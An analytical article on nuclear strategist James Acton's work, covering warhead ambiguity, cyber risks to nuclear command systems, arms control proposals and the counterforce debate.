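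He also wanted a senior Pentagon official, probably the under secretary for policy, to make sure that war plans and purchases took escalation risks into account. He proposed this modest step because he thought relations with Russia and China were too poor for agreed limits. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) pointed out that even unilateral steps involve awkward choices. NATO keeps few troops in the Baltic states and relies on rapid reinforcement, so in a war the United States would probably strike C3I deep inside Russia to buy time. Stationing more troops there would provoke Russia but reduce the need for such strikes. If the United States deployed conventional boost-glide weapons, Russia would use its early-warning satellites to spot them, which would give the United States a reason to attack those satellites.

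### *Is It a Nuke?*

In *Is It a Nuke?* (2020), Acton examined pre-launch warhead ambiguity, which is uncertainty about whether a weapon that has not yet been fired carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. He thought this was more dangerous than uncertainty about a missile already in flight, which the 2015 hearing had focused on in discussing how Russia might react. Only Russia and the United States can launch a nuclear response in the minutes a missile is in flight. A missile on a truck may be in view for weeks, which gives any nuclear-armed state time to do something rash, though less extreme than a nuclear launch.

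Missiles that might be carrying either a nuclear or a conventional warhead became more common as accuracy improved. One early Soviet missile typically missed by about 900 metres, which gave it roughly a 5 percent chance of hitting a building the size of the Pentagon, so it was nearly useless with a conventional warhead. Later missiles could be used for nuclear or conventional strikes, and one dual-use missile costs much less than two specialised ones. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles kept the United States and Russia from building longer-range, ground-launched dual-use missiles, but it never bound China and collapsed in 2019. China's DF-21 missile comes in separate nuclear and conventional versions. Its DF-26, which entered service in 2016, can carry either warhead. Every American, Russian and Chinese aircraft with a nuclear role also has a conventional one.

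Intelligence analysts can misjudge whether a weapon is nuclear because they do not know whether a nuclear warhead exists for it, because two versions of it look alike, or because the warhead is small and hidden. In 1978 the United States could not tell from surveillance flights whether Soviet MiG-23 aircraft in Cuba were the model with a nuclear role. It took months to confirm that they were not, longer than anyone could wait during a war. Confirmation came in February 1979, after a Cuban military magazine printed good photographs.

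A country can also mistake an opponent's nuclear weapon for a conventional one, a "false negative." Before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union shipped to Cuba two similar kinds of coastal cruise missile, one conventional and one nuclear, with about eighty nuclear warheads. American analysts identified the conventional kind at four sites and assumed that the missiles still in crates were conventional too. The US military then planned an invasion without knowing about the nuclear ones. Acton concedes that President Kennedy and his advisers probably knew of some short-range nuclear rockets on the island. But the cruise missiles could also have hit American ships and the naval base at Guantánamo Bay, which might have made a nuclear exchange harder to contain.

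A "false positive" is the reverse, and Acton's main example comes from the Yom Kippur War of 1973. The United States put its nuclear forces on alert that October, partly to warn Moscow against sending troops to Egypt. It had also detected radiation, apparently from a Soviet freighter, and the CIA told President Nixon that the ship was probably carrying nuclear warheads to Egypt. Within days the agency was much less sure, and tests later showed that the detector often registered radiation that was not there. The Soviet Union may have responded to the American alert with one of its own. The episode is good evidence that a false positive can contribute to a nuclear crisis, but weaker evidence about ambiguous missiles and aircraft, because the mistake concerned a ship's cargo.

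Analysts probably err equally in both directions, but political leaders lean towards false positives. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that if the Soviet missiles in Cuba had nuclear warheads, "you must assume" that the aircraft had them as well. There was no clear evidence that the MiG-21 fighters had nuclear weapons, and Kennedy doubted it.

A state that mistakes conventional weapons for nuclear ones (a false positive) may respond to a nuclear threat that nobody made. If it mistakes nuclear weapons for conventional ones (a false negative), it may destroy them without realizing they are nuclear, or it may miss a nuclear warning, leading the sender to think the warning failed and escalate. Such warnings are easy to miss anyway. During the Berlin crisis of 1958–59, the Soviet Union sent nuclear missiles to East Germany to show its resolve, but President Eisenhower probably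 never knew they were there. Acton thinks uncertainty is less dangerous than error, because a leader who knows he is unsure may hold back.

Acton's evidence in 2020 suggested that the problem was fairly limited for China's missiles. China seemed to keep nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades. He estimated that in a crisis the missiles might move up to 200 kilometres from their bases, a distance implied by an old treaty limit on Soviet missiles. On that assumption, brigades with look-alike missiles would mix only if their bases were less than 400 kilometres apart, and he found just one pair that might be close enough. But Chinese missiles travel much further in exercises, and brigades that used the DF-26 for both nuclear and conventional roles would no longer be separate in this way.

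Acton did not expect any state to give up ambiguous weapons, mainly because of the money they save. His recommendations to Washington were more modest:

- Propose that the United States, Russia and China all agree not to acquire ambiguous missiles of intercontinental range.
- Propose that each declare which of its missiles and aircraft are nuclear, conventional or dual-use.
- Require a formal assessment of the escalation risks before the Pentagon buys a new kind of ambiguous weapon, or attacks with or against one.
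- Explain nuclear signals in words, and tell the opponent when aircraft are carrying only conventional weapons.

Acton said in an interview with Brown, in *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, that he liked the ban on intercontinental missiles because it would prevent a new problem without taking away any weapon a country already had. But Russia and China were more interested in such missiles than the United States was, and he admitted they might see the offer as one-sided unless it came with something they wanted.

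### Spying that looks like an attack

The Carnegie Corporation made a second grant in October 2017, for work on cyber threats, and the Carnegie Endowment (2017) named Acton as one of a team of six. In the *Dædalus* article *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) described how an intrusion into nuclear command, control, communications and intelligence (C3I) systems could cause escalation even if the intruder only wanted information.

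A state that finds hostile software in its nuclear networks needs time to work out what the software can do. Even if the software can only spy, the intruder might use the same security hole to insert something destructive. The state also knows that its defences have failed, whereas it rarely learns whether camouflage has hidden its missiles from satellites. It may fear that the intruder now knows where its mobile missiles are and is about to attack them, even though the intruder might have been looking only for reassurance that no nuclear attack was coming.

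Acton described two other routes to the same mistake. Software that one state has planted in an opponent's conventional networks may spread by accident into nuclear ones, especially where the two share equipment. The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

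Acton doubted that anyone could build a "kill switch" for another country's nuclear forces, and thought a "pause button" was the most an attacker could hope for. But fear of a cyberattack could itself do harm. Because a good cyberattack is hard to detect, a government might blame one for an ordinary breakdown. It might also give more officers the authority to launch, or remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of its weapons, in case hackers used those locks against it.

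It is unclear how far governments share this fear. Zhao and Li found it widespread among Chinese analysts. According to the Russian chapter of the 2017 book, which the Carnegie Moscow Center (2017) also published, isolation and heavy protection probably kept the command systems of Russia's strategic forces safe from cyberattack, but the radio links to satellites were more vulnerable. Another Russian scholar, Sergey Rogov, thought cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous of the new threats.

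Acton wanted the president to approve any American cyber operation that would directly affect another country's nuclear forces or C3I, and hoped that states might eventually agree not to interfere with these systems. Nobody could inspect for compliance, but each side might hold back because the other could retaliate in kind. He pointed out that Chinese commercial hacking fell after Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to stop it. He admitted that his proposals almost certainly fell far short of solving the problem.

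### Wu Riqiang's objection

Wu Riqiang, a specialist on Chinese nuclear forces, reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2022), judging the risk that a major war between China and the United States would inadvertently turn nuclear to be "extremely low". He tested three routes to escalation: pressure to use weapons before losing them, an accidental or unauthorised launch, and damage limitation. His case rests on the ability of China's nuclear forces to survive an attack and on Beijing's system for controlling them. Beijing has no need to fire early if enough of its missiles would survive, and local commanders cannot launch on their own as long as central control holds.

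Wu acknowledges the danger. At a Belfer Center seminar, *Sino-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, he named vulnerable Chinese forces, the unplanned mixing of nuclear and conventional weapons, and the confusion of war as its causes. In his article, he also asks both countries to take precautions and show restraint. Acton, for his part, does not think the United States could destroy China's ability to retaliate. They differ more over what leaders in Beijing would believe during a war, with radars failing and missiles under attack. Acton considers the fear of being disarmed dangerous whether or not it is justified.

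Wu's reasons apply most directly to crisis instability in China. They apply less to misinterpreted warning, in which the mistake happens in Washington, because knowing that Chinese missiles are safe would do little to help an American president work out why US satellites had stopped working. They also don't address Russia, whose forces Acton considered more entangled than China's.

No two nuclear-armed great powers have fought a major conventional war, so Acton and Wu have to rely on reasoning and on crises that stopped short of one. Acton argues that the absence of nuclear escalation so far proves little, because crises that could have led to it have been rare. That is fair, but every crisis he cites ended without nuclear use, and he accepts that estimating the probability may be impossible. The Open Nuclear Network's *US-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* is closer to Wu on the overall odds.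 It rates nuclear conflict between the two countries as unlikely and identifies a crisis over Taiwan as the strongest source of pressure to escalate.

More evidence could narrow the disagreement. If Chinese nuclear and conventional missiles share command links, an American strike on the conventional missiles could cut Beijing off from part of its nuclear force, which would count against Wu. His position would be stronger if the links were separate and the DF-26 brigades were too. It would also help to know how American officials respond in exercises when they lose early-warning satellites and cannot tell why.

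The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a large recent expansion of China's nuclear forces and a growing interest in launch under attack, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land. A larger force is harder to destroy, which should make Beijing less afraid of losing it. But a country that plans to launch under attack depends on its radars and satellites for warning, and Acton argued in 2019 that if China adopted such a policy, American strikes on them would become more dangerous.

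## Arms control, nuclear targeting and recent public positions

In 2018 Acton thought relations with Russia and China were too poor for agreed limits on escalation, so most of his advice was for Washington alone. But in January 2020 the Nuclear Policy Program began looking for agreements that the three countries might accept. *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) proposed nine such agreements. Thomas MacDonald is a nuclear engineer, and Pranay Vaddi came from the State Department and returned there before the report appeared.

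They started from New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each until 2026. They wanted its successor to cover only long-range offensive weapons, because talks on everything at once might collapse. Such a treaty would leave out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, missile defences, satellites and all Chinese systems, so they designed the nine proposals to fill those gaps.

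| Proposal | Parties | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential counts of sea-launched cruise and boost-glide missiles, twice a year | US, Russia | Prevent exaggerated estimates |
| Inspections of empty warhead stores | US, Russia | Show that no warheads are there |
| Russian measurements of American interceptor tests, and assurances about launchers in Europe | US, Russia | Ease Russian fears of missile defences |
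| An end to making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons | US, China | Head off a race in warhead numbers |
| Advance notice of missile tests and space launches | All three | Keep a test from looking like an attack |
| Minimum distances between satellites in high orbits | All three | Protect warning and communication satellites |
| Treaty banning missile defences in space | All three | Remove a reason to build more missiles |
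| Treaty setting equal limits on missile launchers and bombers | All three | Prevent an arms race |
| Treaty limiting all warheads | US, Russia | Cover the three-quarters of warheads that New START left out |

Some of these measures would help one country more than another, so the authors expected governments to trade them. Ending production of bomb material would constrain China more than the United States, which stopped almost thirty years earlier and has more than it needs. In return, Washington could promise not to deploy missile defences in space. The launcher treaty would cover ground-based missiles with ranges above 475 kilometres. The authors chose that figure over the more familiar 500 to avoid having to settle an old dispute over one Russian missile's range.

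### Inspecting an empty warhead store

NATO has long worried that Russia keeps nuclear warheads in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory surrounded by NATO members. Russia has renovated storage sites there, but it is unclear whether they hold any warheads. In a conventional war, NATO might bomb the sites to prevent a nuclear strike. Moscow might then expect a wider attack on Kaliningrad, which it would struggle to defend with conventional forces, and use nuclear weapons. This could happen even if the sites held no warheads.

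Acton and colleagues proposed inspecting between two and five pairs of sites, with one site in each pair on Russian territory and the other on NATO's:

1. Each side names sites that its intelligence services suspect, and they agree on a pair. By accepting an inspection, a government formally declares that the site holds no nuclear warheads.
2. Within 25 days the two sides exchange floor plans, along with lists, measurements and photographs of the weapon containers. They also agree on where inspectors may go, which keeps them out of places such as communication centres.
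3. The inspection takes place within 60 days of the choice of site. All traffic in and out stops 24 hours before the inspectors reach the country.
4. The hosts produce a light cylinder, one metre long and half a metre wide, to represent the smallest plausible warhead container. Inspectors may enter any room with an opening that the cylinder fits through, and may check up to two vehicles that could hold it.
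5. The inspectors have twelve hours. The hosts may cover sensitive equipment but must open any warhead container on request. Inspectors can use radiation detectors on covered objects and on containers for ordinary munitions.

This avoids the authentication problem that Perkovich and Acton had considered the most likely obstacle to dismantlement, because an empty container has no secret design to protect. But a government could remove its warheads after the site was chosen and before the inspection. The other side would be watching by satellite, and the authors accepted the remaining risk because the measure was voluntary and meant to build confidence. Under a treaty, inspectors could wait until they arrived to name the site. Heavy shielding might also hide a warhead from the detectors, though longer measurements would help.

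Either side could refuse access to any site, so a storage site that held warheads would probably never be inspected. The method is therefore better at removing false suspicions than at confirming true ones.

Authentication becomes a problem again with the treaty covering all warheads. A state usually has nothing to gain by pretending that an empty container holds a warhead. Just before dismantlement, however, it has a reason to do so, because it could "dismantle" warheads that never existed and keep real ones. Thirteen years after *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, Acton and his co-authors still judged information barriers far from ready for use in a treaty.

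### After New START

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, which left what the Atlantic Council (2026) calls a "hollow shell". The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this mainly to the war in Ukraine and to American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough, given China's buildup. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In July Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, knew of no breach of the old limits by either country but did not expect the restraint to last. (Ankit Panda is a colleague at Carnegie.)

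In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. But they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Advance notice of launches would suit such a dialogue because it limits nobody's weapons and, according to the 2021 report, faces smaller political obstacles than other three-way agreements.

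By 2025 Acton was more pessimistic. *Optimal Deterrence*, his report for the Council on Foreign Relations, called the prospects for arms control bleak and turned to what Washington could change by itself. Two rivals can settle for equal numbers of weapons, as Washington and Moscow did. Part of the difficulty with three is that if the United States wants to be able to destroy the Chinese and Russian nuclear forces at the same time, it needs more weapons than either country has, and neither will sign a treaty that allows this. On this argument, American counterforce policy is an obstacle to a three-way treaty.

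### The case against counterforce

Acton has opposed counterforce since at least March 2010. In a *Foreign Affairs* article that the Carnegie Endowment reprinted, he wrote that developing it further would make international agreement on nonproliferation harder to reach.

Acton's central objection to targeting an adversary's nuclear forces is that it would not work against Russia or China. Both countries can hide mobile missiles under bridges, in tunnels or under camouflage, and move them when no satellite or drone is overhead. Russia can launch its silo-based missiles while under attack, and the Pentagon believes China will soon be able to. Either country can also build more weapons than the United States can destroy. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that nuclear arsenals are becoming much harder to protect, but their detailed case concerns North Korea, and they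 accept that it does not apply directly to bigger countries with better defences.

Planners generally assign two warheads to each missile silo, so targeting every hundred silos that China builds would take two hundred American warheads. If the United States deploys them, China and Russia have more reason to fear for their own forces and to expand them. The Pentagon's estimate of China's arsenal rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024.

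Counterforce also adds to the pressure Acton described in his work on entanglement, which pushes a frightened state to use or scatter its weapons early. He is especially critical of "limited" counterforce strikes, such as an attack on a handful of silos to force the enemy to back down, because the victim could easily mistake one for the start of an attempt to disarm it. A study group at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, endorsed such strikes but acknowledged this danger.

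Acton wants the United States to aim its nuclear weapons only at conventional military forces and war-supporting industry, both of which it probably targets already. If the United States were losing a war over Taiwan, for example, a president might first strike Chinese ships at sea, then ports and airfields, and reserve strikes on power stations and refineries for a wider war. An all-out attack on these targets would destroy China or Russia as a functioning state.

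In *Two Myths about Counterforce*, Acton (2023) responded to the criticism that this would mean bombing cities, which counterforce supposedly spares. Russia's main military command centre is in downtown Moscow, and the headquarters of China's missile force is in Beijing. He also cited an estimate that strikes on China's three new silo fields, in remote desert, could kill millions of people if the population was told to shelter, and tens of millions if it was not. Most would die in Beijing, which is 700 kilometres from the nearest field but usually downwind.

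Acton conceded that his own policy might kill more people than counterforce in an all-out war, depending on the target list, and said a president should choose targets to prevent that. His moral argument is that the policy would make such a war less likely.

### The case for counterforce

Frank Miller, who had objected to the abolition paper in 2009, debated Acton in January 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. In the transcript, CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2024), Miller argues that deterrence depends on threatening what enemy leaders value most. He thinks Putin and Xi most value their own lives, the security services that keep them in power, their nuclear weapons, their armies and their industry. In his view, the two leaders might think they had won if the United States spared their bunkers and nuclear reserves.

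Miller denied that counterforce depends on striking first. He said that the United States has made sure since the end of the 1960s that it could retaliate after an attack, and that retaliation against an enemy's remaining weapons could still save lives. He also doubted that American targeting drives an arms race, because Russia and China had been building up for 10 to 15 years without any new American weapon to respond to.

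Acton replied that leaders who had lost their state, army and industry would take little comfort in surviving missiles. He pointed to the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, when the United States had only about 170 nuclear weapons and Stalin still did not attack the planes supplying the city. This is weak evidence because Stalin had no nuclear weapons yet, so it cannot show whether threatening them would have strengthened deterrence. Acton's better evidence comes from researchers who interviewed Soviet officials at the end of the Cold War. They concluded that the Soviets had built their bunkers out of fear of an American attack and had little confidence that they could win a nuclear war. Miller said classified intelligence supported his view. Acton, who has never had access to it, admitted that good evidence about what leaders value is hard to find.

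On damage limitation, the Livermore group accepts that counterforce could not keep the destruction to a tolerable level, but sees moral value in saving some lives. Acton answers that counterforce puts more lives at risk by making nuclear war more likely. Hypothetically, if counterforce cut the deaths in a nuclear war by a tenth, it would save lives on average only if it raised the chance of war by less than about 11 percent (1 ÷ 0.9 is about 1.11). If that chance were otherwise 1 percent, it would have to stay below about 1.11 percent. The real figures are unknown, but if Miller is right that counterforce strengthens deterrence, it would reduce both the chance of war and the deaths if war occurred.

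The other main argument for counterforce is that it reassures allies. Estonia may doubt that Washington would fight a nuclear war on its behalf unless Washington expects to survive one. Acton thinks allies mostly doubt America's will, above all under Trump, and that new weapons reassure them only until they ask for the next one. He would rebuild the alliances but warn that any ally that acquires nuclear weapons will lose American protection. Miller feared instead that allies would see a change in targeting policy as a weaker commitment to defend them, which could happen even if Acton is right about new weapons.

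It is also unclear how far Acton's policy would calm Russia and China. He expects them to doubt it at first but change their minds over several years if their arsenals grow and the American one does not. But because of entanglement, attacks on conventional targets could still look like counterforce. Acton suggests that the United States consider sparing dual-use command systems, keeping its aircraft away from areas where mobile missiles patrol, and not trailing missile submarines. Each step would make a conventional war harder to fight, and he leaves the decision to planners with access to classified information.

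### If a nuclear war can be won

In their July 2026 paper, Acton and Panda asked what each view in this debate implies for American power, without taking a side.

If the United States can win a nuclear war, in the sense of keeping its own losses as low as possible, then its power depends partly on having enough warheads to destroy its rivals' weapons, and that power is declining. The country has about 1,800 deployed warheads and nearly 2,000 in storage. Russia probably has a few hundred more in total, China may pass 1,000 by 2030, and the United States might have to fight both at once. American industry is in poor shape to respond by building more warheads. The government wants to produce 80 plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, each year, but Los Alamos, one of the two planned production sites, has recently made fewer than ten a year, and the other site is still under construction. The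 best outcome for supporters of the current strategy is that the United States falls behind in an arms race and later catches up.

If nobody can win a nuclear war, the American arsenal remains as powerful as before, as long as enough of it would survive to retaliate. More Chinese warheads do not change this, and an American buildup would gain nothing and risk an arms race. In both cases, the United States loses power if its allies stop trusting it. Acton and Panda add that if the alliances collapsed, Washington might well reconsider damage limitation, since reassuring allies is a major reason for it.

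They also mention a compromise of keeping counterforce against one great power, probably Russia, and planning less ambitiously for the other. This would require fewer warheads, but much of the risk of escalation with Russia would remain. They think the evidence cannot settle the wider question, because nobody has used nuclear weapons for more than eighty years and few crises have come close.

### Modernisation, testing and Ukraine

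Acton opposes a larger arsenal but supports replacing the old one. He has testified about modernisation to the House Appropriations Committee, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In the CSIS debate he said he would keep the arsenal at roughly its present size and spend heavily on command and control, which he considers its most vulnerable part. He has also changed his mind about low-yield weapons over twenty years, and now thinks a president should have some, but not the four types the United States would have if it added a new sea-launched cruise missile. Miller objected that the force dated from decisions made in 2010, when Washington did not treat Russia as a threat or take China into account. Cost is a practical argument for Acton's caution, since the estimate for developing the new land-based missile is now 81 percent above the original budget.

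In 2025 Acton opposed a return to explosive nuclear testing, which the United States stopped in 1992. Supporters of testing want more certainty that ageing warheads still work. Opponents generally argue that other countries would follow and would learn more from new tests than the United States, which has already carried out the most.

Acton signed a public letter in July 2024 against inviting Ukraine into NATO. Membership would commit the alliance to defend Ukraine against a nuclear-armed Russia, and supporters believe this commitment would deter another invasion. Acton does not think Russia's nuclear threats always work. He and Panda point out that, despite Putin's threats, Ukraine kept trying to retake the regions Russia had annexed and seized some Russian territory. He also discussed the war's nuclear risks on *Security Dilemma*, a podcast from the John Quincy Adams Society.

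### Artificial intelligence and the book

Acton has written very little about artificial intelligence and published no major work on it. In the 2026 paper, he and Panda briefly mention it as one of several technologies that make the future of American nuclear forces uncertain. They write that China, the closest US competitor in AI, might use it for surveillance that threatens those forces, or appears to. They are most concerned about missile submarines, but do not estimate how likely such a threat is.

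His book on escalation is under contract with Oxford University Press. He was already writing it at the time of the January 2024 debate, and in September 2026 the Carnegie Endowment still described it as in progress.
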